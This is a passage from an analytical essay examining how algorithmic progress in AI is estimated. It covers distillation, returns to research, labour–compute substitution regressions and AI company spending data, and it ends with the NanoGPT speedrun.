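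For example, suppose that efficiency and training text both double every year. If s is 0.25, a developer with 16 times as much text as a rival has algorithms twice as good, and the fit gives a 1.5-fold efficiency gain per year instead of the true 2-fold gain. If s is −0.25, the fit gives a 3.2-fold gain per year.

Whitfill sees plausible reasons why larger data sets could go with either better or worse algorithms. Companies with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers. But a company with much better algorithms might already lead its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more.

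Whitfill simulated the effect using the actual dates and data sizes from the 2024 study, a true growth rate of 45% a year, and hypothetical differences between developers. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the logarithm of data size was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that the size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

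He also tentatively argues that the published estimate is about nine times too high. β is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, which keep the algorithms the same, but 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Dividing the date term by an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. In a newsletter post, Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

But this correction assumes that only the exponent is wrong, whereas selection also changes the date term. For selection alone to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89. Putting this and the measured rate of 0.90 into the formula gives a true rate of 0.10 − 0.89h, which is negative if training text grew by more than about 12% a year. Training text grew much faster than that, so the formula implies that algorithms were getting worse, which is hard to believe. At least in this simplified version of the equation,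 something other than selection must explain much of the gap between the exponents. Ho and colleagues suggest the limited range of model sizes in their data as an explanation. The direction and size of any remaining bias are unknown.

The 2025 method reduces this problem by estimating k within families of models that use the same algorithms, but it still can't show why b rose.

### Compute from other models, and better data

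A measured algorithmic gain can also come partly from compute that the analyst did not count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, as DistilBERT did from BERT. The data sets used for these fits normally record only the small model's training compute.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on a large model and then trains a small one on its answers with 3 units. The small model performs as well as one from the previous year that took 30 units. A plot of efficiency shows a tenfold gain, even though the small model also depended on the 100 units used for the large one. If the company trained 20 such small models from the same large model and divided the 100 units among them, each would have used 8 units, and the gain would be less than fourfold.

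Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, has the same effect. In both cases, growth in the training compute of large models raises the date term as if someone had found a better algorithm.

Multiplying these savings by the compute of the largest run also doesn't give effective compute. If a company's largest training run used 10^25 operations, distillation can give it a copy of that model that needs less compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation does not let the company produce a more capable model with another 10^25 operations.

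Both language-model studies excluded models they knew were distilled. In 2025, when Ho and colleagues included these models, the central estimate fell only from sixfold to fivefold a year, so known cases of distillation do not seem to explain the fast progress. But companies often don't disclose how they trained a model, and excluding known cases does not remove the undisclosed ones. Ho and colleagues think that OpenAI's o3 might have learned partly from GPT-4.5, and that many recent models used unknown amounts of synthetic data.

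Better data from other sources creates a similar problem. In the 2024 equation, q_D rises both when algorithms learn more from the same text and when developers choose better text, and Ho and colleagues say the equation cannot separate the two. They cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a fixed amount of training text lowered a model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. At around 10% a year, that drop equals more than three years of measured progress, with no change to the algorithm. Ho and colleagues expect this to affect only a small number of models in their data.

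Some of the apparent gain could also come from companies preparing their models for particular tests. The 2025 study checked for this by comparing results on tests that companies publicise with results on tests they do not. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the publicised tests, which is small compared with growth of 0.55 units a year and could easily be due to chance.

Much of the better data is now expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has reported revenue of over $1 billion, and Epoch AI's post puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Some of this money pays for research, but much of it pays for producing data, which a count of algorithm researchers would not include.

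## Regressions on total research inputs

The fits to published models use the date to explain progress. Several studies instead use measured research inputs, such as the number of researchers or the amount of experimental compute, but most fix how much credit each input can get before using any efficiency data.

### Researchers as the only input

The simplest approach, which comes from economics, counts researchers and leaves out compute. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) used it to compare research effort with progress in many industries, and found that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times. Dividing 20 by 4.2 gives returns to research, r, of about 4.8.

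Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and compare it with more elaborate ones. A linear regression, for example, uses the idea production function in logarithms:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − (1 − φ) · log A + λ · log I

Here I is research input, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. With three unknowns, the analyst needs at least four measurements of A, and A has to rise from each measurement to the next because zero has no logarithm. Maximum likelihood removes the need for A to rise every time by adding random shocks to the equation and finding the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. With very little data, Bayesian methods can still give an answer, but it depends heavily on which values the analyst considered plausible beforehand.

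Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to the whole US economy, using yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. They measured A by total factor productivity, which is roughly how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the naive method gives an r of 0.27. Maximum likelihood gave 0.25, and Bloom and colleagues had found 0.32.

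These figures agree well, but they all depend on the assumption that research input affects productivity. When Erdil and colleagues tested this assumption, they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, and could not rule out a value of zero. In 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. When they kept only the versions with a positive λ, r was about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. The estimate of r is therefore precise only if we assume that more research input raises productivity.

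Collinearity explains most of this. When two series have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their effects is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². Productivity and research input had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 yearly figures were as informative as about three uncorrelated ones. Efficiency curves in machine learning are much shorter than that series, and the analyst also has to separate labour from compute.

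A model can assume that random shocks affect each research project separately, or that they make all the research done at one time more or less productive. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice also substantially changes the estimates of λ, φ and r.

### Yearly effort, cumulative effort and the date

Before running a regression, an analyst has to decide whether to use each year's research effort or the running total. Solving the idea production function shows how the two are related. Between times t₁ and t₂,

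A(t₂)^(1−φ) − A(t₁)^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) · θ · (sum of I^λ over the period).

If λ is 1, the sum is the total research effort over the period. The level of efficiency therefore depends on cumulative effort, and how fast it rises depends on yearly effort.

Confusing yearly effort with cumulative effort gives wrong answers once yearly effort stops growing. Suppose that r is 1 and that effort doubles each year from 1 unit to 32, then stays at 32 for three more years. Cumulative effort rises from 63 to 95, 127 and 159, and efficiency rises in proportion, by 51%, 34% and 25%. Efficiency therefore grows 2.5-fold over those three years while yearly effort stays constant, so a regression on yearly effort would have to attribute the gain to something else.

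Estimates of r based on cumulative effort depend on when the count starts. Suppose a field has ten researchers and its efficiency doubles between the end of the second year of the data and the end of the fourth. Counting from the first year, cumulative effort also doubles, from 20 person-years to 40, so r is 1. If earlier researchers had already put in 100 person-years, the total rises only from 120 to 140, and r is 4.5. This is a problem for machine learning because people had worked on neural networks for decades before AlexNet. Cumulative effort also fits too easily. Even the total number of songs released since 2012 would probably fit the AlexNet curve quite well, because a running total can only rise and so will fit almost any improving technology.

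Analysts can also regress either levels on levels or growth rates on growth rates. A regression on levels gives an impressive fit because all the series are rising. Using growth rates removes the shared trend but magnifies measurement errors. If efficiency triples every year and each yearly estimate can be 30% too high or too low, measured growth can be anything from 1.6-fold to 5.6-fold. Yearly changes in the growth of labour or compute could easily be too small to detect amid that much noise.

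A related choice is whether to include a time trend:

log A = a · log L + b · log K + c · t

Without the last term, the trend, the regression attributes the effects of anything else that improved steadily to labour and compute. Suppose that inputs and measured efficiency both triple every year, but free software and better public data would have raised efficiency by 30% a year anyway. A regression without a trend estimates r at 1, while the true value is 0.76. Including the trend fixes this only if the inputs grow unevenly, because otherwise the regression can't separate their effect from the trend. Neither version is reliable for AI, where most of the available series are short and grow fairly steadily.

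Data on individual papers and subfields, like Tamay Besiroglu's, which Shulman mentioned, would avoid the problem of shared trends. But a paper can report a better result because its authors trained a larger model, so the regression would need separate figures for training compute and experimental compute.

### Exponents from pay statistics

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include both labour and compute. They relate the output of AI research, Y, to the two inputs like this:

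Y = constant × K^0.2 × L^0.8

On these figures, 10% more labour adds about 8% to output and 10% more compute adds about 2%. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from US statistics for 2017, not from data on AI, so the figures are weaker evidence for research effort than they appear. In those statistics, companies providing scientific research and development services spent about 80% of the value they added on pay. According to standard economic theory, an input's share of income equals its exponent if markets are competitive and managers choose the best mix of inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the constant, which moves the predicted line up or down, to the AI data.

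They had a good reason not to estimate the exponents by regression, since progress also affects how many people and computers managers pay for. But this doesn't make 0.8 the right figure for AI, because it comes from a much broader industry and AI companies seem to spend their money very differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, which would give labour an exponent of about 0.33 by the same method.

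The input data are also broad. Douglas and Verstyuk measure labour by counting everyone in the United States who works as a computer scientist or computer systems analyst. For compute, they convert total US investment in computers into operations per second and add up the yearly amounts after subtracting depreciation. Using these totals does no harm if AI's share of them stays constant, but that share probably grew. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

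They measure output in several ways, including papers, patents and chess ratings. They also build an index from Papers With Code, a website that collected the best published results on thousands of tests. For each day, they calculate the average percentage by which new results beat the old records, giving more weight to tests that more researchers have attempted. They multiply this average by the number of records broken, divide by the number of tests added over the previous year, and compound the daily results.

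The index measures performance, not algorithmic efficiency. A company can break a record by training a larger model with an old algorithm, so some of compute's contribution to the index comes from training runs, not experiments. The exponent of 0.2 would therefore not measure the effect of experimental compute on algorithms even if Douglas and Verstyuk had estimated it from AI data.

Their main result concerns papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years while compute doubled about every two. An exponent of 0.2 on compute explains the difference, because it turns a doubling every two years into one every ten. But this explanation attributes all the growth in output to compute and none to labour. If the workforce had also doubled every ten years, output would have doubled every 5.6 years according to the equation. The number of workers grew much more slowly after 2000, so the match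 is more plausible for recent decades.

The machine-learning measures improved much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI compute may have grown faster than their series for the whole computing sector. If it doubled every six months, as other researchers found for the training compute of leading models between 2010 and 2022, an exponent of 0.2 would give an output doubling time of 2.5 years. The original compute series with an exponent of 0.8 gives the same doubling time and fits the data equally well, but that exponent would reverse the ranking of labour and compute.

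Douglas and Verstyuk report that their equation explains 66 to 93% of the variation in each output measure, based on 9 to 26 observations. These figures mainly show that the inputs and outputs all rose. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law was the dominant driver of progress and also that people underappreciate labour. Both conclusions can be true in their equation, because compute grew so fast that it contributed a lot to growth despite its small exponent.

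### Compute as the only input

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go to the other extreme and assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They do so because they consider this plausible and it simplifies the calculation.

They want to predict the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model,

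time-horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + r × experimental compute growth).

Growth rates here are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves time-horizon growth. This follows from the assumption that nothing else affects time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did test part of their model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both families, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same straight line on logarithmic scales, and they estimated γ at 0.454. They saw some signs that the line flattens at the top, which would make a compute slowdown delay progress more. But the algorithms stayed the same within each family, so the test cannot show what makes algorithms better. They acknowledge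 in a footnote that these results don't favour their model over others with a constant γ.

An appendix adds labour as an input. It takes a labour weight of 0.67 and an r of 0.95 from Ho and Whitfill's earlier estimates for OpenAI, along with staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. If labour growth stays the same, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

It would be easy to conclude from this that labour hardly matters. Applying the formula to algorithmic progress separately gives a different impression. In the table, compute originally grows fourfold a year, a round number that makes the middle result slightly lower than the appendix's 45%:

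| Labour's weight in research | Fall in algorithmic progress | Fall in time-horizon growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 30% | 43% |
| 1 | 0% | 38% |

Even if better algorithms came entirely from research labour, halving compute growth would still reduce time-horizon growth by 38%. This is because training compute raises the time horizon directly, and OpenAI's staff grew slowly compared with its compute. The forecast is fairly insensitive to the weight given to labour, so it provides almost no evidence about what that weight is.

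Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the same framework to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They divide time-horizon growth by γ, subtract the growth in training compute, and count the remainder as algorithmic progress. Their estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

### Weights from spending

Cunningham and colleagues allow both labour and compute to matter and propose to weight them by what AI companies spend:

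research input growth = (labour's share of spending × labour growth) + (compute's share of spending × compute growth)

returns to research = efficiency growth ÷ research input growth

Growth rates are again logarithmic. The full version treats the compute that runs AI assistants for researchers as a third input.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on experimental compute. If it has chosen the best mix, an extra dollar adds as much research when spent on researchers as on compute, because otherwise the company would move money from one to the other. Increasing staff by 1% costs $10 million and increasing compute by 1% costs $20 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much research. The weights are therefore one-third for researchers and two-thirds for compute.

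This argument assumes that the company minimises costs, getting its research as cheaply as possible at market prices. The assumption fails if the company wants more chips than it can buy. Its last dollar of compute would then be worth more than its last dollar of salary, so its spending would understate compute's importance. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending still shows what a company believes about its inputs. That is useful, but if managers wrongly think compute is the key to progress, they will spend more on it and the method will give it a larger weight.

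Because Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both inputs and for efficiency, they get returns of 1 whatever the weights are. But their sources leave room for other growth rates. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. The 1.6-fold figure for OpenAI's staff in the time-horizon paper is lower still. With efficiency tripling every year, these are the returns:

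| Labour's share of spending | Both inputs grow 3× | Staff 2×, compute 3.3× | Staff 1.6×, compute 3.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One-third | 1 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Two-thirds | 1 | 1.28 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.34 |

The identical values in the first column give the returns when labour and compute grow together, so they don't depend on the weights. If only labour grows, and F is a product of powers of K and L, the returns are r multiplied by labour's share. With an overall r of 1, these returns could be anything from 0 to 1. The weights therefore matter a great deal for predicting what would happen if AI systems supplied abundant labour while compute stayed fixed. That prediction also depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

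Another way to measure research input is to subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending. If spending triples in a year, with half going to salaries that rise 10% and half to compute that gets 30% cheaper, research input grows 3.4-fold. But no standard price index exists for AI research. Erdil and colleagues also warn that when research spending becomes very large, part of the money may only push wages up, and dividing by the average wage may not fully correct for this if new hires are less productive than existing researchers.

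The method's other main assumption is steady growth, which matters because efficiency takes time to respond to changes in input growth. Suppose true returns are 1, and research input switches from tripling to growing tenfold each year. At first, efficiency still triples each year, so the formula gives returns of 0.48. Something like this may already be happening. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this growth out of their main calculation because such compute is probably still a small part of research spending, and because their efficiency estimate comes from an earlier period.

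### The same inputs with a different curve

The choice of efficiency curve changes the returns even more than the choice of weights. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly efficiency growth. Each one implies a different r if research input triples every year:

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency growth | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained models, small scale | 1.5× | 0.37 |
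| Retrained models, frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.83 |
| Fit to published language models | 3× | 1 |
| Time-horizon calculation | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| Ho's best guess for all of training | 10× | 2.1 |

Ho's 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold would by itself give returns between 0.6 and 3.6. The difference between the first two rows comes from scale-dependent improvements. If researchers' work explains only the 1.5-fold growth at small scale, more than half of the 0.83 at frontier scale comes from larger training runs.

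These differences affect what Cunningham and colleagues say about AI systems that improve their own algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their model, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, or about 2.7, raises the index by 6.5 points. Progress then speeds up without growth in any other input if

r × 6.5 × (proportional gain in research effort per index point) > 1.

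With r at 1, each additional point has to increase research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9% per point, by taking the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff attributed to AI and spreading it over a rise of 16 points. They conclude that AI progress has not yet reached the threshold, especially since they think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

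With r at 2.1, however, the threshold falls to 7%, and the same 9% would be enough. With r at 0.37, the threshold would be 42%. The conclusion therefore depends on the efficiency curve, even if everyone agrees on the growth in labour and compute.

However, the 10-fold estimate includes gains from better data and post-training, so if it replaces the 3-fold one, the research input should also include the effort and money that went into those gains. If that broader input also grew tenfold a year, returns would again be 1.

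## Evidence from individual AI firms

Spending shares can be used to weight labour and compute in research, but they don't show how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this, and it matters as soon as one input stops growing. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). One regression gave 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. Another regression on the same data gave −0.10, which means they hardly replace each other at all.

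Neither regression includes a measure of algorithmic efficiency. The estimates are based on how much labour and compute the companies bought, so they can't show how much each contributed to past progress. They are still relevant to what would happen if labour kept growing and compute did not.

### How purchases reveal σ

Compute gets cheaper every year relative to researchers. If running more experiments can replace careful thought, a company will respond by shifting heavily towards compute. If every researcher instead needs a fixed amount of compute, the company will keep the ratio of compute to researchers almost constant, however cheap chips become.

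To turn this into an equation, Whitfill and Wu give F, the combined research input in the idea production function, a form in which σ is constant:

F = [ω · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − ω) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is labour, and ω is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, F becomes K^ω × L^(1−ω).

Like the spending weights, the method assumes that companies minimise costs. If a company pays w for a unit of labour and p for a unit of compute, the ratio of the two marginal products then equals the ratio of the prices:

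[(1 − ω)/ω] · (K/L)^(1/σ) = w/p

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives the equation to estimate:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln[ω/(1 − ω)]

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of log compute per worker against the log price of labour relative to compute. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in that relative price leads the company to use about 2% more compute per worker.

The value of σ has large consequences when compute stays fixed. This table shows how much research input grows if labour and compute start with equal weights and only labour increases:

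| σ | Labour grows 10× | Labour grows 100× | Labour grows 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | 330× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 7.3× | 16× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, adding labour with compute fixed can raise research input without limit, while at 0 it adds nothing. At 0.89 the two are complements, so fixed compute eventually caps research input, but only at about 325 times its starting level. Whether σ is just above or just below 1 therefore matters much less over a tenfold increase in labour than in the very long run.

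Whitfill and Wu are interested in the long run. They imagine AI systems that can fully replace human researchers, running on a fixed stock of chips, so that the number of AI workers rises with algorithmic efficiency. Progress then accelerates under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 − ω)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1.

The last condition is much the hardest to meet.

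### Counting experiments instead of operations

The raw-compute regression treats an operation spent on research as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But as models grow, researchers may need larger tests to learn anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

X = m · K/T

T is training compute, and m accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, m is 1,000.

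One such experiment costs p · T/m. Putting X and this price into the earlier equation in place of K and p gives

ln(X/L) = σ · ln[(w · m)/(p · T)] + constant,

and writing X out in full turns this into

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant.

The only change to the regression is the extra term in ln T. An invented year shows how this can reverse the answer. Suppose that wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, headcount doubles, and research compute and training compute both grow eightfold:

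| | Counting raw compute | Counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per worker | 4 times as much | Half as much |
| Price relative to labour | Half | 4 times as high |
| Implied σ | ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 | ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 |

The company has doubled its spending on compute relative to wages. If compute has become cheaper, the company appears to be substituting compute for labor. But if it is really buying frontier experiments, which have become more expensive, it is spending more because it can't do without them.

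A σ near zero in the frontier regression would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments. But a company with a fixed number of chips could still run more of these full-size experiments if it stopped making its best model more capable. Better algorithms would then reduce the compute needed to train a model that capable, and so the compute needed for each experiment.

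### The estimates

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (These periods add up to 25 firm-years, although the regressions use 27.) Each company gets its own constant, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the estimates. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Test | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
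|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With only four companies, the standard errors in brackets are probably too small. Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger ones that allow for errors in the data (0.66 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the frontier estimate). Even with these, the two main estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

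Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result. This is fair for the frontier regression, but not for the raw-compute regression. In the latter, changing how compute prices are calculated reduces σ to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. Starting in 2020 gives a σ of 1.49, less than one standard error above 1.

The raw-compute regression also leaves out the effect of better algorithms on experiments. If labour becomes 1.6 times as expensive relative to compute every year, a σ of 2.58 implies that compute per worker grows 3.4-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year and experiments benefit fully, effective compute per worker grows about tenfold, while its price relative to labour falls by a factor of 4.8. The implied σ is about 1.5. The frontier regression avoids this problem because better algorithms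 reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a full training run by the same factor.

### One third, every year

Research compute is the weakest figure in the data. The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training compute. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year, and they acknowledge that this makes research compute their coarsest variable.

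With K always equal to T/3, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Substituting T/3 into the frontier regression gives

ln T − ln 3 − ln L = σ · ln(w/p) + b · ln T + constant,

where b is the coefficient that the regression finds for training compute. Rearranging gives

ln L = −σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − b) · ln T + another constant.

Research compute no longer appears in the equation, so the estimate of σ comes only from how a company's headcount moves with relative prices, given its training compute. A regression of log headcount on the same two variables would give exactly the same σ with the sign reversed, because least squares treats both forms of the equation identically. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that when labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, headcount was about 0.1% higher than training compute alone would predict. The estimate describes hiring and provides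 no independent information about experiments.

The substitution also helps explain why the frontier regression accounts for 98% of the variation in research compute per worker (R² = 0.98). Training compute appears on both sides of the equation and varies far more than headcount. If headcount were random, prices had no effect, and training compute varied ten times as widely as headcount on a logarithmic scale, the regression would still have an R² of about 0.99. The raw-compute regression, which lacks the training-compute term, has an R² of 0.86.

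The result is also hard to reconcile with the model itself. If researchers and frontier experiments were perfect complements and the number of experiments never changed, each company would need a constant number of researchers. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's own data as showing that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. σ must therefore be higher than the regression estimate, unless these companies ran more frontier experiments than the one-third rule allows, learned more from small tests, or hired many people who did no research.

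The one-third rule also affects the raw-compute regression, where growth in research compute just reflects growth in the training runs of released models. Companies had good reason to enlarge those runs whatever researchers cost, because larger models performed better. In the regression, this growth appears as a switch from labour to compute.

A test described by Whitfill and Wu gives only weak evidence for the frontier version. If the raw-compute equation were right, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate a great deal. This would be a reasonable test with separate data on research compute. Without such data, any error in the training figures, or any year in which the true ratio was not one third, enters both sides of the equation. This pushes the coefficient on training compute towards 1 and leaves less for prices to explain.

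### Wages, headcounts and shared trends

Much of the wage data is also estimated. DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's give them for 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, pay websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. The DeepMind-only test uses the best wage data and gives similar results, but it still relies on the one-third rule.

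The headcounts include all staff, from researchers to sales. This doesn't distort the growth in compute per researcher if researchers remain a constant share of staff, but that is doubtful for a company like OpenAI, which turned from a research laboratory into a large consumer business. If other staff grew faster than researchers, the figures understate the growth in compute per researcher.

Prices and purchases can also move together for reasons other than substitution. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers becoming more productive, which could raise their pay and let each of them use more compute. To reduce this problem, they use general wages for skilled workers in each company's area as an instrument, a variable that should affect the company's choices only through what it pays researchers. This barely changes the estimates. But local wages also tend to rise over time, so the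 instrument does little to correct for shared trends, and in the frontier regression it falls slightly below the usual threshold for instrument strength.

Shared trends are hard to avoid with these data. Within each company, training compute and headcount mostly rose while compute became cheaper. Giving each year its own constant would remove trends common to all four companies, but it would also leave little variation in the price of compute, because chip prices in a given year are similar for everyone.

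### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and other research, or nine dollars for every dollar spent on final runs. This ratio is 27 times the one that Whitfill and Wu used.

The two ratios come from the same reported accounts. Epoch AI started with $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". It assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, but if final runs cost only $500 million, most of the $3 billion must have paid for something else. Whitfill and Wu took the one-third ratio from these broad categories and applied it to the training compute of released models, a much narrower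 quantity.

An error in the level of the ratio would not change either estimate of σ. If the true ratio had been 9 for every company and year, the constant in the regression would absorb the difference. The estimates are wrong only if the ratio changed with prices. If, at a given level of training compute, the ratio rose by s% whenever labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, the frontier estimate should be −0.10 + s. An s above 1.1 would therefore mean that labour and compute are substitutes rather than complements.

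Data on more companies have since appeared. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings from two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.1 |
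| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.4 |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model. All three shares are of spending rather than operations. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, none of the three companies comes close to spending three times as much on final runs as on other research.

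These snapshots each cover about a year. Because the regression already allows for permanent differences between companies, the relevant evidence is how the ratio of research compute to the compute in the main training run changes at one company over many years. The closest available evidence is OpenAI's recent record. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, and that research and development used about half of it in 2025. The accounts for 2024 imply a share of roughly three-quarters, so research and development compute about tripled. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The ratio therefore probably rose at least threefold in about a year. Although this rise came after the period covered by Whitfill and Wu's data, it makes it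 hard to believe that the ratio was constant over the previous decade.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates of σ inconclusive. They say it remains unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, the point on which the two regressions disagree. They ask AI companies to publish their spending on experimental compute over time and by research area, along with staff figures that separate researchers from engineers.

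Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, gives only partial information about the company's experimental compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, about five times as much as a year before. But Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it is divided, so nobody can calculate the experimental share from the filing.

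The prospectus also gives reason to doubt the method itself. Anthropic reports that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, which undermines the assumption of cost minimisation. Tom's Hardware reports that the company bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute in any year therefore reflects earlier prices and guesses about demand, so comparing it with current prices could give the wrong σ even if every figure were accurate.

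## Fixed compute, sudden changes and proposed experiments

AI companies have mostly added researchers and chips in the same years, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two using their records. Cases where one input changed and the other didn't are more informative, even when they are small or messy. The cleanest so far is a public race where the hardware for the final run never changes.

### Seven hundred times faster than GPT-2

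The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. According to its public log, *modded-nanogpt*, the model must reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text. This target matches the loss of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. His 45-minute run from May 2024 is the first entry. METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 people up to March 2026, by which time they had cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain.

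Cunningham and colleagues give a much larger figure. They write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR cites nearly the same number, 707, from an analysis by Parker Whitfill that keeps the hardware fixed. The speedrun log accounts for a factor of 31, and the remaining factor of about 23 is an estimate of progress before the log begins.

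The 707-fold gain on fixed hardware is a saving in time, not in operations, so it includes methods that let a chip do more operations per second. Examples are lower-precision arithmetic and FlashAttention, which gets the same result while moving less data around the chip. In operations alone, Whitfill and Hans Gundlach each estimate a gain of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Dividing 707 by that range leaves a factor of 17 to 26 from getting more operations per second out of the same chips.

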